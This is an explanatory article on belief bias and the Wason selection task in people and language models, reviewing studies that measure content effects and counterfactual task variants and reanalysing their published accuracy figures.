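# Content effects and counterfactual task variants in language model reasoning

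## Form, content and the two kinds of test

Content effects are differences in reasoning accuracy that arise when problems have the same logical structure but different subject matter. Psychologists have reported them in people since the 1920s. In the last few years, researchers have also found them in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a related line of research, researchers test models on counterfactual variants of tasks the models already do well, such as addition. Each variant changes one of the task's conventions, so that the same general method gives different answers. Both lines of research address whether a model handles a problem's form separately from its subject matter.

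### One syllogism written twice

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments much like this one:

> No cigarettes are cheap.
> Some addictive things are cheap.
> So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Now swap the cigarettes and the addictive things:

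> No addictive things are cheap.
> Some cigarettes are cheap.
> So some cigarettes are not addictive.

Most people find the first conclusion obvious and the second one wrong. Yet both arguments are valid, because they share the form "no A are B, some C are B, so some C are not A". Whatever the letters stand for, a C that is a B cannot be an A, since no A is a B.

The form of a problem is the structure that determines its correct answer regardless of what the words refer to. Its content is what the words refer to, together with the knowledge and beliefs they bring. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so validity depends on form alone. Plausibility (or believability) is a property of a single statement and concerns the real world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) counts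 a statement as plausible if it is factually true and implausible if it is false. This definition ignores degrees of plausibility, but it makes plausibility binary, like validity.

Both arguments above are valid, but the first has a plausible conclusion and the second an implausible one. Invalid arguments can also have plausible conclusions. For example, it is true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the second argument's premises, which could still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

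A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so an experimenter using these definitions cannot make a valid argument's conclusion unbelievable and keep all its premises true. In the second argument, the false premise is that no addictive things are cheap. If someone misjudges this argument, the error may come from the odd premise as much as from the odd conclusion.

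### Belief bias in people

Belief bias is the content effect in judging arguments. People accept believable conclusions as valid too often and unbelievable ones too rarely. In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates four short prose passages each, on subjects such as police dogs and smoking. The students had to decide whether a conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the passage was true. Each student saw one problem of each type: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable.

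The students accepted 92 percent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 46 percent of those with unbelievable ones. For the invalid arguments, the figures were 92 and 8 percent. Validity therefore affected acceptance only when the conclusion was unbelievable. Psychologists still argue about why the bias is stronger on invalid problems. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main accounts in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. In one, people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, and in the other, they misunderstand what logical necessity means.

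The design rules out some alternative explanations. People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and this error could be mistaken for belief bias. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises that keep their meaning when reversed, such as "no A are B". In a second experiment, with 64 students, one group received the premises without the surrounding prose. In a third, with 32 students, the instructions were rewritten to stress that the answer should be "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias was weaker in these two experiments than in the first, but still large, so it is unlikely that the students had simply misunderstood the task.

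Some of the students also thought aloud as they worked, which gives a rough idea of where belief affects their reasoning. Those who mentioned only the conclusion went with belief 70 percent of the time on valid but unbelievable problems, and 73 percent of the time on invalid but believable ones. Those who began with the premises and then moved to the conclusion did so 30 and 54 percent of the time. Starting from the premises evidently reduced the influence of belief but did not remove it. The students also did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, everyone judged two valid, unbelievable problems, which were about different subjects and arranged the terms of their premises differently. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. These results are about what chance would produce, and Evans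 and colleagues took them as a sign of a conflict within each person.

### The content effect as a number

To compare models with one another, Bertolazzi and colleagues reduce belief bias to a single figure. They sort the problems into the same four groups and measure the accuracy in each. Then they calculate

> content effect = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

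where each term is the accuracy on that group, as a fraction between 0 and 1. In both brackets the accuracy on problems where plausibility points to the correct answer comes first, and the accuracy on problems where it points to the wrong answer comes second. The result runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that plausibility alone settles every verdict, and a negative value means a bias against plausible conclusions.

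Suppose a model gets 95 percent of the valid plausible problems right, 75 percent of the valid implausible ones, 90 percent of the invalid implausible ones and 60 percent of the invalid plausible ones. The difference is 20 points for valid problems and 30 for invalid ones, with a mean of 25 points, or 0.25. Anyone who saw only the average accuracy of 80 percent would think the model fairly competent and miss that its accuracy falls from 92.5 percent when belief and logic agree to 67.5 percent when they disagree.

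The same arithmetic works for the students of 1983, whose acceptance rates convert directly into accuracies:

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Average accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 95% | 75% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Students, experiment 1 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Students, experiment 2 | 86% | 62% | 87% | 34% | 67% | 0.39 |
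| Students, experiment 3 | 91% | 53% | 94% | 33% | 68% | 0.50 |

A general habit of answering "valid" does not inflate the measure if the habit is equally strong for plausible and implausible conclusions. It raises accuracy on valid problems and lowers it on invalid ones, but within each group the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible conclusions stays the same.

A value of zero is harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random scores zero, and so does one that calls every argument valid. The two differences can also cancel. If a model correctly judges 90 percent of both valid and invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 70 percent of those with implausible conclusions, the differences are +20 and −20 points and the content effect is zero, even though content clearly affects the model's accuracy. The formula detects a bias towards the verdict that matches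 the conclusion's plausibility, but a general loss of accuracy on implausible material shows up only in the four separate accuracies.

### The Wason selection task

The other classic human finding comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

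The correct choice is D and 7, because a D with anything but a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 and the F are useless, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3 and any number behind an F. Most people choose either D alone or D and 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and counted four standard selections. With abstract rules like this one, the correct pair made up only 19 percent of these selections, compared with 36 percent for the equivalent of D alone and 39 percent for D and 3. Even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of such problems in earlier work cited by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*.

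In another version, the cards represent people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct cards are beer and 16, and far more people find this pair than find D and 7. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 75 percent of participants solved a similar version in 1982, when Richard Griggs and James Cox asked them to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers. Across the experiments that Ragni and colleagues pooled, the correct pair made up 64 percent of the standard selections for rules about what people may or must do.

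Part of the jump from 19 to 64 percent may not be due to content, because, as Ragni and colleagues point out, the drinking-age versions also changed the task. With letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas with the drinking-age rule they take it for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. A fairer comparison is probably with everyday factual rules, such as which means of transport someone takes to which destination. For those rules, the correct pair made up 29 percent of the standard selections, a gain of 10 points over the abstract rules, compared with 45 points for the drinking-age rules.

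Belief bias and the selection task also involve different contrasts. The content of a syllogism can conflict with the correct answer, whereas the content of the abstract card problem is arbitrary, because people have no beliefs about what should be on the back of a card marked D. Lampinen and colleagues use "content effect" for both, meaning that reasoning is more accurate when the content supports the correct inference than when it conflicts with that inference or has no bearing on it. They also write versions with made-up words. These words should have no effect on accuracy, so they give a baseline for telling whether other content helps or hinders reasoning.

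### Changing the content or changing a convention

In all these experiments, the content varies but the form stays fixed, so the correct answer doesn't change. A valid argument about cigarettes, for example, is still valid when it is rewritten to be about astronauts.

A second kind of test keeps the procedure but changes a convention, which changes the correct answer. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses addition as one example. In ordinary base-10 addition, you add the digits column by column and carry one whenever a column reaches ten. In base 9 you do the same but carry at nine. So 36 + 47 is 83 in base 10. In base 9 the right-hand column comes to thirteen, which is nine plus four, so you write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. Someone who understands the method can do both sums, but someone who has only learned many base-10 sums will tend to write 83.

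The default condition is the usual convention for a task, the one most examples in the training text follow. A counterfactual variant changes that convention in a stated way, but the new condition need not be unfamiliar. Programmers often use base 16, for example, and Wu and colleagues state that they are not looking for conditions outside human experience or absent from the training text.

The word "counterfactual" can mislead here because it ordinarily refers to what would have happened if some event had gone differently, as in "if it had rained, they would have cancelled the match". Working out what would have happened takes knowledge of how this world works. The base-9 problem requires applying a known procedure under a different rule, and involves no alternative history.

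The two kinds of test sometimes overlap. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks is a set of logic problems whose premises they rewrote to clash with common sense, which is effectively a change of content. The distinction is still worth keeping because mistakes mean different things in the two cases. Researchers look for answers that lean towards what is believable when content varies, and for answers that would have been right under the default when a convention varies.

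### What a drop in accuracy could mean

A model that fully separated form from content would be equally accurate on both versions of the cigarette syllogism and on a third version about invented creatures. It would add as accurately in base 9 as in base 10, if the two were equally hard. It could still apply a faulty rule of inference, but it would then make the same mistakes whatever the problem was about.

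Real systems, including people, fall short of this, and a drop in accuracy alone does not show why. There are at least six possible explanations, and several can be true of the same model at once.

- The reasoning steps themselves use content. A model may get from premises to conclusion partly through what it has learned about cigarettes and addiction, and have no content-free procedure underneath.

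- Content affects only the final answer. The model works out the form correctly, and its knowledge about the conclusion then tips the verdict. The right result might still be recoverable from its written working or its internal state.

- The model recalls answers and does not derive them. High accuracy on the familiar version then overstates its ability, and the variant gives the truer picture. Wu and colleagues treat recall and reasoning as the two ends of a continuum, so this can hold in part.

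- The variant is harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 run slightly longer on average than in base 10. A flawless general method would not care, but any method that sometimes slips will slip more often when there is more to do.

- The model has not understood the changed rule. It may go on adding in base 10 because the instruction had no effect. Researchers test for this with a comprehension check, a simpler question that has a different answer under the new rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). A model that fails the check has failed at something, though not necessarily at addition.

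- The procedure is general but less practised. Someone who learned to drive on the right can drive on the left, with more errors at first. On this account the model has one method for every base and carries it out less reliably where it has seen fewer examples.

Recall and lack of practice are especially hard to tell apart as explanations, since both imply higher accuracy on common conventions than on rare ones. One way to distinguish them is to give the model extra reasoning steps or a few worked examples, which should help a model that has a general but unreliable method much more than one that has only stored answers.

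## Three logic tasks given to people and to language models

The findings so far on belief bias and the selection task concern people. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave the same problems to people and to language models. The first version, from 2022, tested only models. For the published version, they recruited 985 people online and reworded the models' prompts to match what those people read.

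The main experiments tested five models that were current in 2022 and 2023, so the results describe systems of that period. Three were trained only to predict text: Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the medium and large versions of Google's PaLM 2 (PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L). The other two, Flan-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, were also trained to follow instructions. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering in these experiments.

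### New problems with three kinds of content

Classic puzzles such as the drinking-age rule appear in many articles and course materials, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new problems for three tasks.

The easiest task is to complete a comparison. One item begins "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and offers the endings "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". A second version reverses the premise, so the correct ending is false in the real world. A third version replaces the nouns with made-up words such as "vuffs" and "feps".

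For the syllogisms, the team built twelve sets of four arguments. The four arguments in each set use the same three nouns, such as flowers, animals and reptiles, and cover the four combinations of valid or invalid with believable or unbelievable. The team avoided statements of the form "some X are not Y", such as the conclusion about cigarettes and addictive things, because negation causes its own difficulties for both people and models.

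In the Wason task, one realistic rule is that children who are playing games must have finished their homework, and a sentence of context introduces a parent who is checking. One arbitrary rule is that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. People and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be correct one time in six.

Each person answered one question from each task, so nobody could carry a method over from one item to the next. The models chose from a fixed list of answers. For the syllogisms and the cards, Lampinen and colleagues scored them like this:

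> chosen answer = the answer *a* with the largest value of p(*a* | question) − p(*a* | baseline prompt)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model assigns to that wording, and the baseline prompt contains the instructions without the problem. The subtraction corrects for a general preference for one phrasing, such as "valid" over "invalid". The team used uncorrected probabilities for the simple inferences because the answers to those are themselves the believable or unbelievable statements, so the correction would have removed the bias they wanted to measure.

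### Simple inferences and syllogisms

People and models were all highly accurate on the simple inferences, and content had no significant effect on accuracy for either group (for people, p = 0.20). But accuracy was so high that it probably hid an effect. The models were less confident, as measured by the gap in log-probability between their first and second choices, when the correct answer was unbelievable. Chinchilla also showed a much stronger content effect on this task when the team removed the instructions before the question.

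Syllogisms gave a clear result. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same verdict (all p ≤ 0.01). For three of the models, the published regressions are simple enough that their coefficients convert directly into accuracies:

| | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic disagree | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.31 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 0.58 |
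| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |

PaLM 2-M's content effect is between those of the students in the first (0.65) and third (0.50) experiments of 1983. When belief favored the wrong answer, its accuracy was far below chance, so it must often have answered by belief. Chinchilla's effect is smaller, but its average accuracy was only 59 percent, so the smaller effect isn't evidence of better reasoning.

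Most of the effect came from believable conclusions, which both people and models tended to accept whether or not they followed from the premises. With unbelievable conclusions, their verdicts generally depended more on validity. The content effect was significantly larger for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones in people, PaLM 2-L, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M did not show this difference.

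With nonsense words, the PaLM models could still distinguish valid from invalid arguments fairly well, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 were strongly biased towards calling every argument valid. GPT-3.5 did respond to validity when the arguments used familiar nouns, so its sensitivity to form seems to have depended on the argument having meaningful content.

Individual problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, even within one condition. This held for the simple inferences (t(832) = 3.49, p < 0.001) and for the syllogisms (t(345) = 4.98, p < 0.001). For two syllogisms of the same type, a difference of 10 percentage points in human accuracy was associated with a difference of about 5 points in model accuracy.

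Models were less confident on problems that people answered slowly, both for simple inferences (t(655) = −3.39, p < 0.001) and for syllogisms (t(353) = −2.03, p < 0.05). On the simple inferences, model confidence was about 0.37 standard deviations lower for each doubling of human response time. The team compared only cases where people and models were both right or both wrong, so accuracy does not explain the link. Long sentences or rare words might explain it, since they could slow people down and make a model less certain.

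### The card task

Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance (17 percent) on the card problem. Those who took longer were more accurate (z = 4.44, p < 0.001). For participants who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, the accuracy estimated from the regressions was about 38 percent on a typical realistic rule and 16 percent on an arbitrary one. For everyone else, the figures were 12 and 8 percent. The faster group scored below chance because more than half of them chose the two cards that matched the rule's wording.

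Lack of effort may be part of the explanation, but offering a second sample a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer made little difference. People spent about 12 seconds longer on realistic problems. They still did significantly better on these problems after the team controlled for response time, but the difference was not significant in the faster group alone (p = 0.24).

All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. The advantage was significant for Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 (all p < 0.03) and marginal for the other two (p ≤ 0.08), whose accuracy varied a lot from rule to rule. For GPT-3.5, the regression implies accuracy of 73 percent on a realistic rule of typical difficulty and 11 percent on an arbitrary one. Some rules were exceptions: models and people did poorly on the realistic rule that skydivers must have a parachute, but most did well on an arbitrary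 rule linking French words to positive numbers.

The team also tested rules made by shuffling the parts of the realistic ones, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute." The models stayed well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did better than on the originals. Accuracy fell to near chance on rules that contradict expectations, such as one saying that skydivers must have a wetsuit, with a parachute still among the cards. Familiar parts therefore seem to help even when a rule makes no sense, as long as it doesn't conflict with what the model has learned.

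Realistic cards might also be easier to classify. To check this, the team tested whether Chinchilla could tell, for example, that "surgeon" matches "work as a doctor" better than "janitor" does. The model did about equally well on all types of rule.

The nonsense rules are a less useful baseline here than in the other tasks because they involve fewer steps. For the rule "If the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", the cards directly state more or less of each, so there is no step like recognizing that "shoes" is a plural word. This may be why the PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well on nonsense rules as on realistic ones.

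The models and people made different errors. People mostly made the matching error, the equivalent of choosing D and 3. The models' odds of choosing the correct pair over the matching pair were 10 to 24 times those of the faster human group. But their odds of choosing a useless pair over the matching pair were also 10 to 17 times as high. In the homework example, the useless pair would be the child eating dinner and the child whose homework is done, since neither could be breaking the rule.

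### How much depends on the method

When Lampinen and colleagues scored the models with plain probabilities, several models labelled every syllogism valid. Those whose answers varied still favoured believable conclusions. On the card task, this scoring raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy above 75 percent in every condition, including arbitrary and nonsense rules, while other models got worse. The errors also changed, in some cases becoming more like human errors. Every model that performed above chance still did better on realistic rules. The direction of the content effect is therefore well supported, but its size and the contrast between human and model errors are much less certain.

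Removing the instructions usually changed little, except for Chinchilla's result on the simple inferences. The team also gave five worked examples, but only to Chinchilla. The examples slightly reduced its content effect on syllogisms but increased it on the card task, where the model improved noticeably on realistic rules and hardly at all on arbitrary ones. If Chinchilla had a general method that only needed prompting, the examples should have helped with both kinds of rule.

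Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, brought a strong model to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. It helped most when the prompt demonstrated exactly the kind of reasoning required. This suggests that the larger models could carry out the steps in unfamiliar material but often didn't when they had to answer immediately. Some newer Gemini models showed similar content effects on the syllogisms and cards.

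### Two reasoning systems or a movable threshold

Belief bias and the selection task did much to motivate the theory that people have two reasoning systems, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and explicit. On this view, belief bias occurs when the slow system fails to correct an intuitive answer. The human results on the selection task fit this theory fairly well, since people who took longer were more accurate. On the syllogisms, there was only marginal evidence that extra time helped when belief and logic disagreed.

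Accounts of the timing conflict. *When fast logic meets slow belief* presents evidence that people process logic and belief in parallel, with information about validity available early. If so, it is puzzling that some reasoners ignore this information. One suggestion is that belief bias is an average over different strategies, with some answers based on validity and more based on belief.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that their models bear on the two-systems theory, because a single network gave content-biased answers without chain of thought and much more consistent ones with it. This shows that producing both kinds of answer doesn't require a separate symbolic system. People may still have one, and the team accepts that human reasoning may involve control mechanisms that the models lack.

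The second theory comes from signal detection, a method for separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Call it a hit when someone accepts a valid argument and a false alarm when they accept an invalid one. Each argument seems more or less strong, and valid arguments seem stronger on average. A person answers "valid" whenever the strength exceeds some threshold. In the simplest version, discrimination is

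> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A value of zero means that the person cannot tell valid from invalid arguments at all.

Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed in 2010 that belief changes only the threshold for accepting a conclusion. In their account, people accept believable conclusions on weaker grounds but are just as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The table below compares an invented reasoner who behaves exactly this way with the students from the 1983 study.

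| | Hits | False alarms | Difference in points | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reasoner, believable | 98% | 84% | 14 | 1.0 |
| Invented reasoner, unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1.0 |
| Students, experiment 1, believable | 92% | 92% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Students, experiment 1, unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 38 | 1.3 |
| Students, experiment 3, believable | 91% | 67% | 24 | 0.9 |
| Students, experiment 3, unbelievable | 53% | 6% | 47 | 1.6 |

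The invented reasoner seems to reason better about unbelievable conclusions if we compare the raw differences of 14 and 38 points, but its discrimination never changes. Dube and colleagues argued that researchers had made this mistake for decades. The students' results don't fit Dube and colleagues' theory as neatly, because even d′ is higher for unbelievable conclusions. However, the experiments were small, and the rates combine answers from different people.

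Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants gave both verdicts and confidence ratings. As Dube and colleagues had claimed, believability generally did not affect how well people told valid syllogisms from invalid ones, but there was evidence of an effect that depended on individual reasoning ability. The simple version of the model fitted well enough for researchers to use it without confidence ratings.

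Another way to remove the threshold is to show people two syllogisms at once and ask which is valid. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) did this in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, and belief bias disappeared. But when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they were again more accurate with unbelievable conclusions. The threshold therefore probably explains most, but not all, of the human effect.

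The model data can test the threshold theory more directly than the two-systems theory, because each model has hit and false-alarm rates for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. But the interaction that Lampinen and colleagues report, a larger content effect for believable conclusions, is not the right test, because a general tendency to answer "valid" is enough to produce it. The invented reasoner gets 98 percent of valid arguments and only 16 percent of invalid ones right when the conclusions are believable, and 69 percent of both when they are unbelievable. This is a very large interaction with no change in discrimination. The models that showed the interaction were also the ones that were good at recognising valid arguments and poor at rejecting invalid ones. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M may have lacked it simply because they didn't tend to answer "valid" in this way.

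In a further, more informative experiment, Lampinen and colleagues had Chinchilla choose the correct conclusion of a syllogism from all the possible ones, instead of answering "valid" or "invalid". It was far more accurate than chance and showed relatively little bias. This result fits both the threshold theory and the possibility that a model works out the form correctly before its beliefs affect the verdict. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because it comes from one model, its accuracy was much lower with the corrected scoring, and its bias increased when it saw worked examples.

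### Rules for conduct and arbitrary rules

The realistic card rules were more familiar than the arbitrary ones, came with a scene, and mostly concerned what people should do. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, focused on the last difference. Deontic rules state what someone must or must not do, as in "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." Descriptive rules state an arbitrary regularity, such as that any card with a multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on its other side. Abe and colleagues left out rules that only permit something, because nobody can break them, so there would be no card to turn over.

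They wrote 80 problems of each kind and tested nine models with publicly available weights. Four of these were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The models could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every necessary card and no others. Without worked examples, the results were:

| | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules | Gap in points |
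|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.0 |

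The deontic advantage also appeared in every model when the prompt included one worked example of each kind. Asking the five other models to reason step by step (chain of thought) widened the gap in four of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised accuracy on deontic rules from 62.5 to 83.8 percent and lowered accuracy on descriptive rules from 52.5 to 45 percent.

Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, because few people have learned that guards must unlock doors in sunny weather. The wording may explain some of it. One sample prompt has the rule "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color" and cards showing a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The expected answer is the spiral and green. But the prompt doesn't say that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. A very literal reader should therefore turn over the triangle too, because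 a spiral on its back would break the rule.

The best reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, may have read some rules in this way. When neither half of a descriptive rule contained a negation, it turned over the equivalent of the triangle in 40 percent of problems. It never turned that card over when only the second half was negated, in which case even a literal reader could leave it alone. Its errors on rules with two negations fit the same reading. For the rule that a card without a musical note has no feeling word on its opposite side, it turned over an extra card showing the word "Fast". That card has no musical note, so the rule literally applies to it. These two patterns account for 17 of the model's 24 errors on descriptive rules. If these 17 errors counted as correct, its gap would shrink from 30 points to about 10. The other models made many errors that this reading doesn't explain.

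Abe and colleagues used the negations to compare two explanations for human errors on this task. Under confirmation bias, people choose the cards that would confirm the rule. Under matching bias, they choose the cards that the rule mentions and ignore any "not". The predictions differ when a rule contains a negation, for example that no card with an odd number has an uppercase letter on its other side. Matching bias predicts that people will choose a card showing D, because the rule mentions uppercase letters. Confirmation bias predicts that they won't, because the card could only refute the rule. People tend to choose it, which is correct for this rule.

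The models' choices mostly favoured matching. On deontic rules, gpt-oss-20b chose the necessary second card in 55 percent of problems when neither half was negated. It did so in 95 percent when only the second half was negated, which made the necessary card also the one mentioned. The reasoning models' errors on descriptive rules went against matching, perhaps because of the literal reading. Overall, these results are closer to human errors than those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose models made fewer matching errors than people did. But the two studies used different models, scoring methods and limits on how many cards to choose, so they don't show that newer models have become more like people.

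### Copied errors or a useful habit

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could acquire content effects from text. First, models could copy human errors. People reason badly about unbelievable and meaningless material, and a model that learns to predict their writing reproduces the errors in it. Second, models could adapt to what people usually write about. Most of what people write is believable, so a model predicts text better if it expects believable conclusions. People might have acquired the same habit because most situations they reason about are familiar.

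The similarities between people and models don't settle which explanation is right. A problem that is hard for both could be one that people often get wrong in writing, or one where belief is an unusually poor guide. Matching errors seem to support copying, although a model that predicts words from the words around them could also favour the cards named in a rule without having seen a person make this mistake. The differences on the card task count against simple copying of human errors, because the models of 2022 and 2023 often avoided the most common human error and made others that people rarely make. But articles about the puzzle often explain the correct answer, and a model could copy that too. Both explanations may be true, since human writing is mostly believable and also contains human errors.

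To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model on text that is mostly believable but contains no reasoning errors. Belief bias should still develop if it is an adaptation that makes predictions more accurate, but not if it is copied. Lampinen and colleagues propose manipulating training data to find out which features produce the bias, and repeating the test with an amount of text closer to what a person encounters, but their own study did neither. If models copy the bias, removing faulty arguments from the training text should help remove it. If the bias makes their predictions more accurate, they would probably also need training on problems where believability does not predict the answer.

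## Measuring belief bias in syllogisms across many models

The five models in Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, measured belief bias in 14 newer models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They found it in 12 of the 14, and almost none in the most accurate models. Both results need careful interpretation, because the measure also responds to a general tendency to reject arguments, and a model that makes almost no mistakes cannot show much bias.

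### Forty syllogisms in four versions

Poddar and colleagues began with 40 arguments, mostly syllogisms from earlier psychological studies, and wrote three more versions of each. One replaces the nouns with made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one swaps the order of the premises, and one does both. This gave them 160 problems, 76 valid and 84 invalid.

A problem is congruent if logic and intuition agree, meaning that the argument is valid and its conclusion believable, or invalid and unbelievable. In an incongruent problem, the two conflict. For example, "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk" is incongruent because the argument is valid but its conclusion is false. Belief bias is measured as accuracy on congruent problems minus accuracy on incongruent ones.

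In every prompt, the team asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises and required a one-word answer, "correct" or "incorrect". They used four prompts: one with no examples, one with a single worked example, one with four, and one with no examples but an instruction to think step by step. They ran each prompt at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, and took a majority vote where answers could vary. This gave 1,920 verdicts per model.

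Changing the prompt made little difference. Adding four worked examples lowered average accuracy from 82.7 to 79.1 percent, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Asking for step-by-step thinking had no clear effect, but the prompt still required a one-word reply, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had nowhere to write the steps.

### A bias towards rejecting arguments

The average bias was 10.8 points (p = 0.028). Much of it comes from the mix of problems. The made-up conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable, but Poddar and colleagues counted all 80 of them as unbelievable. Their totals imply the following groups:

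| | Believable | Unbelievable or made-up |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

The congruent problems are therefore mostly invalid (64 of 82), and the incongruent ones mostly valid (58 of 78). A program that always answered "incorrect" would get 78 percent of the congruent problems right and 26 percent of the incongruent ones. It would show a "belief bias" of 52 points even though its answers don't depend on the content of the problems.

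The content-effect formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this by giving the four groups equal weight. The published figures include each model's accuracy on congruent and incongruent problems and the share of valid arguments it accepted, which is enough to calculate the content effect to within a few points. The only unknown is how many of the invalid arguments the model accepted had believable conclusions, so the last column below gives the range of possible values, in percentage points.

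| | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Congruent | Incongruent | Reported bias | Content effect, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | 5 to 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | 10 to 13 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 42.8% | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 41.9% | 62.0% | 41.2% | +20.8 | 12 to 18 |
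| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 50.7% | 70.6% | 57.7% | +12.9 | −4 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | 13 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 92.1% | +7.5 | 8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% | +1.9 | near 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 | near 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | near 0 |
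| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | 88.9% | 75.5% | 83.4% | −7.9 | 0 to 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | 13 to 15 |

With equal weights, the average falls to between 4 and 6 points, and seven of the 14 models have an effect of 5 points or more. Llama 3.2 3B, the most biased model in the original ranking, rejected most arguments. Gemma 3 27B appeared biased against believable conclusions because it accepted most arguments, valid or not, but with equal weights it has one of the largest effects in the human direction.

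These figures are still rough because they can't separate unbelievable conclusions from made-up ones, and because the 18 valid problems with believable conclusions are only nine arguments, each in two premise orders.

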